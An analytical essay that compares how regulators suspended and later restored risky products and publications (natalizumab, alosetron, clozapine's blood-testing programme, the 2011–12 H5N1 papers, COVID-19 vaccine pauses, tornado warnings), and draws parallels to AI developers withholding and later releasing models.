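In March 2006 the FDA's outside advisers voted unanimously for natalizumab's return and asked for a mandatory patient registry. FDAnews' *Panel Recommends Returning Tysabri to Market* reported that they also voted 7 to 5 to let patients use it as their first MS drug. The FDA was more cautious and approved it for patients who had not responded well enough to other treatments or could not tolerate them. The label, quoted in slides by Katz of the agency's neurology division, only "generally" recommends limiting the drug to these patients, so doctors kept some discretion.

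Patients also had to take natalizumab on its own, because the first two had been taking it with Avonex, another MS drug. The FDA did not know whether the combination had contributed.

FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)* sets out the rules of the new programme, TOUCH. Only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centres could handle the drug, and only enrolled patients could receive it. Each patient needed a brain scan before starting, so that doctors could later tell PML from a worsening of MS. Doctors had to evaluate patients three and six months after the first infusion and every six months from then on, and report on them to Biogen Idec.

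In June 2006, the FDA told patients that no one could predict who would get PML and that there was no known way to prevent or cure it. Nobody claimed that the drug had become safer. Of the five safety grounds for widening access, the agency relied mostly on the drug's benefits, which were larger for patients who had run out of alternatives. It also relied on safeguards, but these could only catch infections early and help researchers learn why they happened.

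Biogen Idec and Elan ran the arrangement themselves and sent the FDA periodic reports. This was its weakest part, because the companies that profited from natalizumab were also counting the harm it did.

### What the count revealed

Worldwide, the number of cases rose steadily after the drug's return.

| Count up to | Cases of PML | Patients treated | Cases per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 study | 3 | 3,116 | 1.0 |
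| January 2010 | 31 | About 66,000 | 0.5 |
| January 2012 | 201 | About 96,582 | 2.1 |
| June 2015 | 566 | About 143,000, judging by the rate | 4.0 |

The 2015 figure comes from *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis*, which gives an interval of 3.64 to 4.30 per 1,000 and warns that doctors often miss or misclassify PML. Even the lower end is well above the 2006 study's upper limit of 2.8. The 2006 result still holds for the study's own patients, who had taken natalizumab for a year and a half on average. But the risk grows with time, and by 2015 many more people had been on the drug for years.

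The low rate in 2010 is misleading for the same reason. It included patients who had recently started treatment, which made the drug look safer than it was for those who stayed on it. The UK safety notice *Natalizumab (Tysabri▼)* reports that 23 of the 31 cases occurred after at least two years of treatment, when the rate was between one and two per 1,000.

A warning that the risk rises after two years helps doctors decide when to stop treatment, but doesn't help much in deciding who should start it. To identify patients at higher risk, researchers looked for antibodies to the JC virus, which show that a person has been exposed to it. Bloomgren, Richman and colleagues (2012), in *Risk of Natalizumab-Associated Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy*, tested blood samples taken from 54 MS patients before they developed PML. All 54 had the antibodies, compared with roughly 55% of MS patients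 on natalizumab. If the antibodies were unrelated to PML, the chance of all 54 patients having them would be 0.55^54, or about one in 100 trillion.

How safe the drug is for patients *without* antibodies is less certain, because it depends on a zero. By the rule of three, up to 3/54, or 5.6%, of PML cases could still occur in patients who test negative. About 45% of patients test negative, and the overall rate was then 2.1 per 1,000, so their risk could be as high as

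0.056 × 2.1 / 0.45 ≈ 0.26 per 1,000.

Bloomgren and colleagues put it at 0.09 or lower. Either figure is a small fraction of the average risk.

The FDA cleared a commercial version of the test in January 2012. FDA's *New risk factor for Progressive Multifocal Leukoencephalopathy (PML) associated with Tysabri (natalizumab)* (2012) combines the antibodies with two other risk factors: treatment beyond two years and earlier use of drugs that suppress the immune system. The risk was below 1 in 1,000 for patients with only the antibodies and 11 in 1,000 for those with all three factors. The agency also advised doctors to retest patients periodically, because the test misses about 3% of people with antibodies and anyone can catch the virus later.

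Doctors have since divided patients more finely by the level of antibodies in their blood. Croatia's medicines agency, HALMED, published a table titled *PML risk estimates per 1,000 patients in anti-JC virus antibody positive patients*. For patients who never took immunosuppressants, it lists the risk of PML in the fourth year as 0.4 per 1,000 at a low antibody level and 7 per 1,000 at a high one. Robert Fox, a neurologist at the Cleveland Clinic who did not work on the 2012 study, told Practical Neurology (2012) that natalizumab is "a different drug for different patients".

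The overall rate stopped rising in 2016, at about 4 per 1,000. This would be expected if doctors were using the test to steer high-risk patients away from the drug, but other changes in who took it could have had the same effect.

Researchers could work out these risks only because people kept taking natalizumab and some of them fell ill. The 2006 decision exposed patients to a danger that nobody could yet predict, and what researchers learned from their cases later made the drug safer for others. The decision was defensible because patients had to be told about the risk and agree to the programme before taking the drug, and because someone was counting the cases.

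### Alosetron: back because patients asked

Four years before natalizumab's return, the FDA brought back alosetron (Lotronex), a drug for women with irritable bowel syndrome. According to BioCentury's *FDA finds a way for Lotronex* (2002), it was the first product the agency had allowed back after a safety withdrawal.

The FDA approved alosetron in February 2000, and the manufacturer withdrew it that November. By then the FDA knew of at least 49 cases of ischemic colitis, in which the bowel loses its blood supply, and 21 cases of serious complications from constipation. Some patients had died or needed surgery.

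Many patients wrote, telephoned and testified in public to get Lotronex back, according to *Bowel drug to go back on market*. Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, replied in an open letter, *Letter Regarding Lotronex from Dr. Janet Woodcock* (2000), noting that most had written about how severe the condition can be. The manufacturer reopened negotiations and applied again in December 2001. In April 2002 the FDA's advisers recommended a restricted return, and the agency agreed in June.

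The drug's safety record had worsened since its withdrawal. By March 2002 the FDA had received reports of 84 cases of ischemic colitis and 113 of serious constipation, with two deaths in each group and 45 operations in all. The drug had been off sale for 16 months, so most of the additional cases must have happened before the withdrawal and been reported late. A count taken on the day of a withdrawal can therefore badly understate the harm. The reports were voluntary, and there was no reliable record of how many people had taken the drug, so they could not be used to calculate a rate like the one for natalizumab.

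Lotronex returned to the market for a narrower group of patients. FDA's *Lotronex (alosetron hydrochloride) Information* limits the drug to women with severe, diarrhoea-predominant irritable bowel syndrome, generally lasting six months or longer, after doctors have ruled out other bowel abnormalities. Restricting a drug to severe cases exposes fewer people to it, and those who take it have more to gain, but it does not make the drug safer for each of them.

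Victor Raczkowski, an FDA official, told reporters that there had been "a lot of pressure not to do it" and that the decision rested on strong demand from patients. Demand is imperfect evidence of benefit because it comes from patients the drug helped and not from those who died of colitis. But patients with severe symptoms know how much they would risk for relief, which a trial average does not show.

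The consumer group Public Citizen thought the FDA should never have approved alosetron. Its newsletter, Worst Pills, Best Pills, pointed out that four trial patients had developed ischemic colitis before the approval, and accused the agency of overlooking them. In August 2000, when the count had reached 26 cases, the group had petitioned for a ban on the drug outside research. Very few patients have used alosetron since its return.

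### Whether the restrictions prevent harm

Every REMS must include a timetable for assessments, but in 2013 the health department's inspector general found that the FDA mostly did not know which programmes worked. HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Lacks Comprehensive Data To Determine Whether Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* examined assessments of 49 programmes. Nearly half of these had problems, according to Pharmacy Times' *FDA Lacks Information Necessary to Monitor Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies*. BioCentury's *OIG questions effectiveness of REMS* reported that only seven of the 49 programmes were meeting all their goals. The other 42 did not necessarily fail, because some may have met their goals but lacked the data to show it.

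The inspector general had similar trouble with two programmes for opioid painkillers. *FDA's Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategies* notes that doctors were prescribing fewer opioids, but that poor data made it hard for the FDA to tell whether the programmes had worked.

Better data would solve only part of the problem. When a programme covers every patient in the country, no patients are left outside it for comparison. The programme may also have the wrong goals, because a manufacturer can certify every doctor and register every patient without preventing any injuries. Natalizumab's registry was useful mainly because it recorded whether patients developed the infection itself.

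### Clozapine: a restriction that may have done harm

Clozapine is an antipsychotic that can cause severe neutropenia, a near-total loss of the white blood cells that fight bacteria. The FDA approved it in 1989 with restrictions that lasted until 2025. By the end, the programme covered about 149,000 patients, who needed blood tests weekly for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and monthly after that. The pharmacist was supposed to check that the doctor had reported an acceptable result before dispensing more.

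The system never worked as designed. In 2015 the manufacturers merged six separate programmes into one, and users ran into website failures and long phone waits. A new administrator took over in 2021 and also had problems. The FDA feared that patients would miss their treatment, so it repeatedly chose not to enforce some of the rules.

FDA's *Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS) for Clozapine Products* (2024) examines whether the drug's danger has changed since 1989, whether doctors now understand it, and whether they are testing their patients' blood. In 1989 few psychiatrists knew how to monitor blood counts, but doctors have since learned a good deal, and medical training and standard reference works now cover monitoring.

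The evidence about the danger was mixed. The original label put the risk of severe neutropenia at 1.3% in the first year. A study of 6,488 American veterans, which FDA (2024) published separately, found a risk of about 0.4% and one death definitely due to neutropenia. But the veterans were mostly older men, and about 70% of those who stayed on the drug had close to weekly tests for the first six months, so the study could not show what would happen to other patients with less testing. The FDA therefore concluded that the risk was unchanged.

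Two other studies, based on insurance claims, found that new patients had a median of 2.1 tests a month in one study and 3.1 in the other, when they should have had four. About 37% had no recorded test in the month before they started the drug. Even so, the FDA's studies found very few deaths or hospital stays from severe neutropenia. The agency could not tell which doctors in the claims studies were taking part in the programme, and admitted that it did not know how much the programme affected testing.

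The argument that restricting clozapine did harm starts with the drug's benefits. It is the only drug approved for treatment-resistant schizophrenia, and the only one approved for reducing suicidal behaviour in people with schizophrenia. In a two-year trial of 956 patients at high risk of suicide, 24% of those on clozapine made a serious suicide attempt or were hospitalised because of imminent risk, compared with 32% on another antipsychotic. At those rates, about 80 more patients in every 1,000 would have such a crisis on the other drug. Yet in 2023 only about 12% to 18% of Americans with treatment-resistant schizophrenia were receiving clozapine.

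It is uncertain how much of this shortfall the programme caused. In a survey of 196 doctors who had prescribed clozapine, almost 60% agreed that the requirements had delayed treatment, but 68% thought that the advantages of the blood-testing rules outweighed the drawbacks. The survey could not include doctors who had never prescribed the drug because of the paperwork. Many patients would have gone without it anyway, because they dislike frequent blood tests or fear its other side effects.

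FDA staff had also written that fully enforcing the rules could have delayed or stopped treatment for more than 45,000 patients a year. In a correction, FDA (2024) deleted this claim and wrote instead that 64,208 patients had received clozapine through exceptions to the rules. The new number is larger but supports a weaker claim, because some of those patients might have completed the missing steps without the exceptions.

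The agency put the question to its advisers on November 19, 2024. FDA's *Final Summary Minutes of the Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee* (2024) records that they voted 14 to 1 that the programme's reporting rules were not necessary for safe use, and by the same margin that its compulsory training was not necessary either. Some members expected testing to decline without the programme but considered this less dangerous than leaving schizophrenia untreated. The one member who voted to keep the reporting rules thought they were useful during the first 18 weeks, when the risk is highest. Keeping the rules for only those weeks would have applied them when they were most likely to save lives, though the start of treatment is also when paperwork is most likely to put people off.

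The programme ended on June 13, 2025. FDA (2025) still recommends the same blood tests, and the drug still carries the agency's most prominent warning. But pharmacists no longer have to see a result before dispensing the drug, and doctors no longer report blood counts to a central registry. If testing lapses and more patients die, the FDA will have to discover it from voluntary reports and medical records, and its announcement includes no number of deaths at which it would bring the programme back.

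## The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012: publication blocked, then allowed

In December 2011, a US advisory board asked two journals to leave details out of papers on bird flu. Just over three months later, it advised publishing them after all. A journal can't take back what it has published, because readers keep it, whereas the FDA could have taken natalizumab off the market a second time if the drug had turned out worse than expected.

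### What the board asked the journals to leave out

H5N1 influenza, or bird flu, rarely infects people, but it kills about 60% of those it infects, according to the World Health Organization (WHO). In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin reported laboratory evidence that the virus could gain the ability to spread between mammals. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams. Fouchier submitted his paper to Science, and Kawaoka submitted his to Nature. The US government then asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review both papers.

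The board wanted the journals to publish the general conclusions without the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work to do harm. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) called this recommendation non-binding, and the health department passed it on to the authors and editors. The board had never made such a request. In 2005 it had reviewed papers on reconstructing the 1918 pandemic flu virus and supported open publication.

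Board members explained their position in a January 2012 article, reprinted in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). They had agreed unanimously that the potential harm from full publication was "of unusually high magnitude" and exceeded the benefits. They did not say what finding would change their minds.

The editors would consider leaving the details out only if flu researchers and health officials around the world had some other way to see them, according to NSABB's *Draft Report on HPAI H5N1 Research that May Warrant Alternative Communication* (2012). The compromise therefore depended on a system for sharing them that the government said it was working on but nobody had built yet.

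### Why the board changed its mind

In February, the WHO brought together 22 experts, including Fouchier, Kawaoka, the journals' editors and officials from the institute that had funded the work. They agreed that nobody could set up such a channel quickly, and most preferred to publish both papers in full after a delay. CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012) reported that Paul Keim, the board's acting chair, and Anthony Fauci, who ran the funding institute, dissented on full publication.

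The delay was partly meant to give scientists time to explain the work to the public. Peter Sandman, a risk communication consultant, feared they would try to educate people out of their concerns when the decision had already been made. He thought society should decide how much safety is enough, rather than "experts who have a horse in the race".

The authors also presented unpublished data and clarified their results at the WHO meeting, then revised their papers. The board met again on March 29 and 30. It voted unanimously in favor of publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and 12 to 6 in favor of publishing the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's revised paper after some further scientific corrections.

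NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) explains that the majority of the board no longer thought the papers would help anyone do harm in the near term. The authors had explained more clearly what their altered viruses could do, and the viruses looked less dangerous than the board had feared. Of the five safety grounds, the one that applies here is that the board had overestimated the danger. The board learned this from the authors, who wanted to publish, and outsiders could not compare the old manuscripts with the new ones.

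The majority also thought the benefits were larger than they had seemed in December. New information about how the virus was evolving in the wild suggested that the findings could help health officials watch for dangerous strains and choose which vaccines to stockpile. In accepting the board's advice in April, Collins (2012) acknowledged in *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review* that this information was unpublished. The board had also heard a classified security briefing, so outsiders could read its reasons but not much of the evidence behind them.

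The majority worried that withholding the details would make the United States appear to be keeping useful health information from its partners. Countries where bird flu circulates supply virus samples to foreign laboratories, and in 2011, after years of difficult negotiation, the WHO's members had agreed that these countries should share in the benefits.

The board also seems to have applied a different test in March. In January, its members had weighed harm against benefit and found the harm greater. In March, the board said it strongly supported open publication unless the information could be directly misused to cause significant harm soon, or the risk was too great for any benefit to justify. A paper whose harms slightly outweigh its benefits fails the January test but could pass the March one, so some members might have changed their votes without changing their estimate of the danger.

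### Full publication or none

At the March meeting, the board asked about the promised channel for sharing the details with selected scientists. Officials replied that they had not yet found a workable one.

Export law was one obstacle to restricting who could read the details. Export controls, which are meant to stop dangerous technology from spreading, normally exempt basic research, but only while scientists share their results openly. If the authors agreed to this restriction, they would lose the exemption, and the controls could then apply when they sent the details to a colleague abroad. WRVO (2012) reported that this was a big reason the board came to favour publishing everything.

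The board later described the choice as "binary". The government had only two options, to allow open publication or to restrict the results severely, for instance by classifying them.

To see how much this matters, suppose that the details are worth *B* to public health if the right scientists have them, and that the expected harm is *H* if everyone has them. A restricted channel would deliver most of the benefit, say 90%, and a quarter of the harm. The three options are then worth

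publish everything: *B* − *H*

share with selected scientists: 0.9*B* − 0.25*H*

share with nobody: 0.

With *B* set at 10, the table gives the result for two levels of harm.

| Option | Net value if *H* = 8 | Net value if *H* = 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything | 2 | −2 |
| Share with selected scientists | 7 | 6 |
| Share with nobody | 0 | 0 |

The restricted channel is the best choice in both columns. If that channel is unavailable, the best choice in the first column is to publish everything, even though the danger has not changed. Someone who saw only the change in advice might wrongly conclude that the danger had fallen.

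The missing channel can't explain the board's whole reversal, though. In January its members had written that the harm of full publication exceeded the benefits. That puts them in the second column, where losing the channel is a reason to share the details with nobody. To recommend publication, they also had to lower their estimate of the harm, raise their estimate of the benefits, or count secrecy as a harm in itself, and the majority did all three in its findings.

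In April 2026, Anthropic had an option between withholding Mythos Preview and releasing it to everyone, because it could let about 50 organisations use the model without giving them a copy. Sharing the flu papers only with approved readers would have been less secure, even with a good system for doing so, because every reader would have known the details and could have passed them on.

### The dissent

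The six members who voted against publishing Fouchier's paper thought it could help someone do harm in the near term. They also doubted the benefits, because the virus might evolve differently in nature than in a laboratory, and the existing surveillance system was poorly equipped to catch a fast-spreading strain before it escaped. Too much attention to the laboratory findings might even distract the people doing the monitoring.

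One of the six, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, complained in a letter of April 12 that NIH officials had designed the meeting's agenda and list of speakers "to produce the outcome that occurred". The letter soon leaked. CIDRAP's *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (2012) gives the fullest account, although Osterholm's own research centre published it. Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reported the complaint for Nature, which was waiting to publish one of the papers.

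Osterholm thought officials had been looking for a way out of a dilemma more than for a careful assessment of risks and benefits, though he did not allege a sinister motive. The experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work did similar research themselves, so the board's decision would affect them. He said the board had heard from nobody who fought bird flu in the field and called the security briefing one of the most incomplete he had ever heard. Susan Ehrlich, a retired judge who had also voted no, said the letter made "very valid points".

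Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible for the meeting, replied on April 25. According to CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she wrote that the agenda was meant only to produce a rigorous discussion. She said her office had sent members a draft eight days before the meeting and had found no comments from Osterholm and no suggestions of other experts to invite. A US Department of Agriculture official and a WHO official had covered surveillance and control, and many members had told her the briefing was thorough. She added that the board's experts were chosen for their impartiality, and that Osterholm himself had presented some of the views he said were missing.

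Patterson's last two points are her best. Osterholm's failure to object beforehand is weak evidence that the agenda was balanced, and an official from an agency's headquarters is not quite the field worker he had asked for. She did not really answer his complaint about the technical experts. The people who know most about such work are usually the people who do it, but the board could have asked specialists in a neighbouring field to check the experts' claims. Osterholm's complaint is more credible because he had voted to publish Kawaoka's paper, so he was not against publication in general. The meeting was closed, so outsiders could not judge for themselves.

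Even so, the public learned more about this disagreement than about most of the AI decisions. The board published its vote and the minority's reasons within days, while CAISI's verdict on Fable 5's safeguards appeared as one sentence in a statement by Anthropic.

### What nobody could take back

Despite the board's advice, the Dutch government used its export law to stop Fouchier, who worked in the Netherlands, from sending the revised paper to Science, as CIDRAP's *NIH endorses recommendation to publish H5N1 studies* reported. Nature published Kawaoka's paper in early May. After the Dutch government relented, Science published Fouchier's in June, in a free-to-read issue devoted to H5N1.

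From then on, neither government could undo the decision. A journal can retract a paper, but that only marks it as unreliable and doesn't remove existing copies. Of the cases outside AI, this is the closest to publishing a model's weights. But a reader of a biology paper still needs a laboratory, materials and skill to use it, while someone who downloads weights needs only a computer to run the model.

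Publication also let independent scientists judge from the papers whether the board had been right about the danger. By then, discovering that the board had been wrong could no longer protect anyone. OpenAI released smaller versions of GPT-2 first and watched what people did with them, but the journals had no weaker version of the withheld details that they could test in the same way. Under the December compromise, the journals would have published only the general conclusion, which would have warned the public but also told other laboratories that the experiments could succeed.

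In November 2012, the board listed four criteria that might justify restricting such a paper in future: the research produced a virus that could do substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures would be inadequate, and a wrongdoer would need little further information and only accessible skills and equipment. The board did not require a paper to meet all four, and it admitted that applying them takes judgement. The criteria would have been more useful a year earlier, when the authors could have learned from them what they had to disprove. The board did already have a general guide from 2007 for weighing risks and benefits, which it had used both times.

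### From reviewing papers to stopping experiments

The board argued repeatedly that review should start before a manuscript is finished. If officials review a project before it begins, scientists can choose a safer way to answer the same question, and there may be no dangerous details to withhold. On March 29, 2012, the first day of the board's second meeting, the US government issued a policy requiring agencies to review certain risky research they funded.

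Thirty-six leading flu scientists had already announced a voluntary 60-day moratorium on January 20, covering experiments that might make the virus spread more easily. They extended it after the WHO meeting without setting an end date, and ended it in January 2013. The moratorium was easy to reverse, but it covered only new experiments, not the two already done.

In October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories, the US government paused new funding for experiments expected to make influenza and two other viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department adopted a system for reviewing such projects individually. The government issued a broader policy in 2024.

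President Trump then took a much stricter approach with an executive order in May 2025, which suspended federal funding for what the order called dangerous gain-of-function research, meaning work that gives a pathogen new and harmful properties. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reported that 40 projects suspended that year were still on hold in September 2026. About half concerned tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

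The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 policy on July 20, 2026. It bans federal funding for seven kinds of work, including making a pathogen spread more easily and recreating an extinct one, if they could seriously harm society. The 2011 experiments would probably be ineligible for federal funding today, and so would the reconstruction of the 1918 virus, which the board supported publishing in 2005.

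A single independent body reviews projects that might fall under the ban and is supposed to advise within 90 days. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and it must report on its recommendations every year, so it should be easier to check than the meeting Osterholm complained about. Scientists or institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The ban does not cover privately funded work.

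The 2025 suspension lasts until agencies have issued detailed guidance and the new review process is in place. The policy gave agencies until mid-November to issue guidance to research institutions. Unlike the flu scientists' moratorium, the suspension has a stated condition for ending, but the condition is administrative. Meeting it would not show whether any of the 40 projects is safe.

Scientists disagree about the policy. The American Society for Microbiology said it would make the country less able to respond to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter oversight, told reporters that the rules were so uncertain that they could be either too loose or too strict. Researchers have to predict whether an experiment might seriously harm society,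 and in 2012 specialists split 12 to 6 on a similar question even though they had the finished results.

The 2026 policy has few provisions on papers. It suggests that journals consider reviewing manuscripts about such research more strictly, and it lets funders require precautions with sensitive information. In 2012 all the board's members, including the six dissenters, called for a secure way to share dangerous findings with the scientists who need them, but the policy does not create one.

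## What suspension and return do to public trust

In March 2012, the flu board worried that secrecy would make countries that supply virus samples distrust the United States. When governments suspended two COVID-19 vaccines in the spring of 2021, critics instead feared that the suspensions would scare people away from vaccination during a pandemic.

One prediction is that when an authority raises an alarm and later lifts it, people trust the system more because they see that someone is watching for danger. A rival prediction is that people decide it was a false alarm and ignore the next one. Both could be partly right, because a patient might admire a regulator for suspending a vaccine and still ask for a different brand.

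### Ten days without the Johnson & Johnson vaccine

On April 13, 2021, the CDC and FDA paused US use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. Six women had developed a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot after about 6.8 million doses, about one case per million. When the agencies lifted the pause on April 23, they knew of 15 cases in about 8 million doses, so the known rate had doubled. The vaccine had not changed, but the agencies had decided that its benefits outweighed the risk, and they added a warning about the clots.

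In *Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)*, Salmon, Schuh and colleagues (2022) followed public opinion before, during and after the pause. They surveyed 89,083 American adults who had landed on unused web addresses. About 6% of those invited took part. The researchers counted unvaccinated people as hesitant unless they planned to get a vaccine as soon as they could.

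Among the unvaccinated, the hesitant share rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and by 0.4 points a day during it, then stopped rising. The slowdown at the start of the pause could be chance, but the one at the end was statistically significant. This trend doesn't by itself show that people were reassured, because willing people were getting vaccinated and leaving the group throughout, which would have raised the hesitant share of those who remained even if nobody had changed their mind. The study's counts allow a rough correction by calculating hesitant people as a share of everyone surveyed.

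| Period (2021) | Unvaccinated, among everyone surveyed | Hesitant, among the unvaccinated | Hesitant and unvaccinated, among everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the pause | 68.0% | 62.7% | 42.6% |
| During the pause | 64.1% | 67.0% | 43.0% |
| After the pause | 61.1% | 65.8% | 40.2% |

On this measure, hesitancy hardly changed during the pause and fell slightly afterwards. The study had no comparison group of Americans without a pause, so hesitancy might have fallen sooner without one. Among Latino, Asian and Native American respondents, hesitancy had been falling but began to rise during the pause, which is the study's best evidence of harm.

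The second survey also described the pause to people and asked how it had affected them. Their answers depended heavily on whether they already trusted the CDC.

| Reported effect of the pause | Trust the CDC | Do not trust the CDC |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in vaccine safety monitoring | 46.6% | 19.1% |
| Less trust in vaccine safety monitoring | 13.3% | 51.6% |
| More likely to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine (unvaccinated people) | 44.4% | 12.7% |
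| Less willing to take the Pfizer or Moderna vaccine (unvaccinated people) | 22.4% | 63.8% |

Both predictions were right about some people. People who trusted the CDC mostly saw the pause as a sign that the system worked, while those who didn't saw it as confirmation of their doubts. Of the unvaccinated, 48.3% said they were less willing to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and 43.1% said the same of the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines, even though those use a different technology.

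These answers probably exaggerate the effect, because people are poor judges of what changed their minds, and someone who already distrusts the CDC can use the question to say so. Some people also misunderstood the news. Only 12% of those who knew that the problem was blood clots mentioned that it mostly affected women. *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause* (Mishra and Dexter, 2024) also found gaps in public understanding of the CDC's messages.

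### AstraZeneca in Europe

Some European countries suspended the AstraZeneca vaccine and others didn't, so researchers could compare them. By March 10, 2021, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) had received reports of 30 people with blood clots among about 5 million recipients, no more than it would expect in the general population. Governments began to suspend the vaccine anyway, and 17 EU countries had done so by March 16, according to *Information and vaccine hesitancy*. On March 18 the EMA said the vaccine's benefits outweighed its risks, and most countries soon resumed using it.

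Jain and Lorgelly (2022), in *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe*, compared 19 countries that paused and resumed the vaccine with nine that never paused. They measured how much uptake changed in each group and attributed the difference between the two changes to the pause, a method called difference-in-differences. The method is valid only if uptake in both groups would have followed the same trend without the pause, as it had before March. They also adjusted for how many doses each country received.

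The share of adults with a first dose of any COVID-19 vaccine was 0.52 percentage points lower in the countries that paused, a difference that chance could easily explain (*p* = 0.86). Uptake of AstraZeneca's own vaccine was 0.56 points higher, which could also be chance. But the first of these estimates is imprecise. A *p*-value of 0.86 corresponds to an estimate about 0.18 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is about

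0.52 / 0.18 ≈ 2.9 points,

and the 95% interval is roughly

−0.52 ± 1.96 × 2.9, or −6.2 to +5.2 points.

The study therefore rules out a collapse in vaccination, but not a drop equal to several percent of the adult population. Uptake is also slow to reflect lost confidence when vaccines are scarce, because if a nervous person turned down an appointment in March 2021, somebody else in the queue would usually take the dose. People in countries that never paused could also read about their neighbours' suspensions, which would shrink any difference between the groups.

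Surveys of intentions avoid the problem of the queue. De Vries, Claassen and colleagues (*The impact of the AstraZeneca suspensions on the public's vaccination intentions*, 2022) surveyed 2,628 people in the Netherlands, some just before the country suspended AstraZeneca's vaccine and some just after the suspension ended. Willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine did not change significantly, but trust in the government's campaign fell by 0.2 points on a five-point scale. People were 0.7 points less willing to take AstraZeneca's vaccine than COVID-19 vaccines in general. Some of that gap may have existed before the suspension, because it is a difference between products rather than a change over time.

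Other evidence also points to damage to AstraZeneca's brand. Jain and Lorgelly cite a poll from March 12 to 18 in which people in France, Germany, Italy and Spain were more likely to call its vaccine unsafe than safe, unlike in earlier polls. *Trust and COVID-19 vaccine hesitancy* describes research finding that people in Italy switched to Pfizer's vaccine, especially in regions where more people had searched online for side effects.

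The largest effect came from Luxembourg and the regions around it, where a survey was running when the EMA held its press conference. In *Can a supranational medicines agency restore trust after vaccine suspensions?*, Albanese, Fallucchi and Verheyden (2022) compared people who answered shortly before and shortly after 5 p.m. on March 18. Willingness to get vaccinated had been collapsing, then jumped from about 33% to 82%. The estimate relies on only 128 people, and the 95% interval for the increase is 21 to 83 points. Fifteen governments also brought the vaccine back within hours, so nobody can separate the effect of the agency's statement from the effect of the governments' decisions. The increase is believable, but I wouldn't put much weight on its size.

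The studies suggest that a short suspension with a public explanation did little lasting damage to trust in vaccination generally, and more damage to trust in the suspended brand. They don't show that the suspension raised trust overall.

### Tornado warnings that come to nothing

The vaccine studies cover a few weeks around one alarm. The second prediction is about what people do the next time, which tornado warnings test better because Americans receive so many of them. The National Weather Service tracks how many tornadoes it fails to predict and its false alarm ratio, the share of warnings not followed by a tornado (Trainor, 2015).

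In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Simmons and Sutter compared tornadoes in places with different false alarm ratios, holding other conditions constant. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed between 12% and 29% more people and injured between 14% and 32% more. The estimates vary with how the areas were drawn and the period over which false alarms were counted. The most likely explanation is that people who have had many false alarms are slower to take shelter, though casualty figures don't show people's reasoning.

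Forecasters can reduce false alarms, but there is usually a trade-off. The National Weather Service's *Reduced Tornado Warning False Alarm Rate by 31% Since April 2011* describes how the office in Birmingham, Alabama, cut its rate after a deadly outbreak. The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* reports that forecasters' skill had not changed in recent years but they had set a higher threshold for warning, so they missed more storms and gave people less time. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and warning time affected casualties about equally, so a service can't save lives just by warning more often.

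This research supports the second prediction, but only part of it applies to AI. People can see for themselves that no tornado came, but when a developer withholds a model and no disaster follows, the model may have been harmless or withholding it may have worked. The vaccine pauses were not clear false alarms either, since the clots turned out to be real. Tornado researchers also measure the effect of a long record of warnings from a public agency that sells nothing. The public has heard only a few prominent warnings about AI models, and they came from companies that sell them. Releasing one model after warning about it may do little to weaken public trust in the next warning, but doing so repeatedly could weaken it a lot.

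### "Scare, hype, release"

Some people think AI companies already make a habit of using warnings about their models as publicity. Soon after Fable 5 went on sale, the cognitive scientist and AI critic Gary Marcus wrote in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* that Anthropic had "played the media like a fiddle". He pointed out that the company's valuation had jumped after the April warning, and that it had then "tacked some guardrails on" and sold the model to anyone who could pay. He also accused several Anthropic employees who had been behind OpenAI's GPT-2 announcement in 2019, including Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, of repeating a routine of "scare, hype, release".

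Marcus is right that the pattern happened twice and that Anthropic had something to gain from it. But a sincere company with a dangerous model would also have attracted publicity and investors, so the jump in valuation doesn't show what Anthropic believed. Marcus also cites the fact that the world had not ended in the two months since April, but the public didn't have the model during that time. The new safeguards also had a real effect, since Anthropic's automated attacker succeeded far less often against them than against the old ones.

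A kinder view is that Anthropic was sincerely worried and explained itself badly. Its published tests support the view that the worry was sincere, and it did not explain what changed between June 2 and June 9. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, acknowledged that some observers saw the emphasis on danger as marketing, but called it reasonable to give a few users the full model and everyone else a guarded version while security teams caught up.

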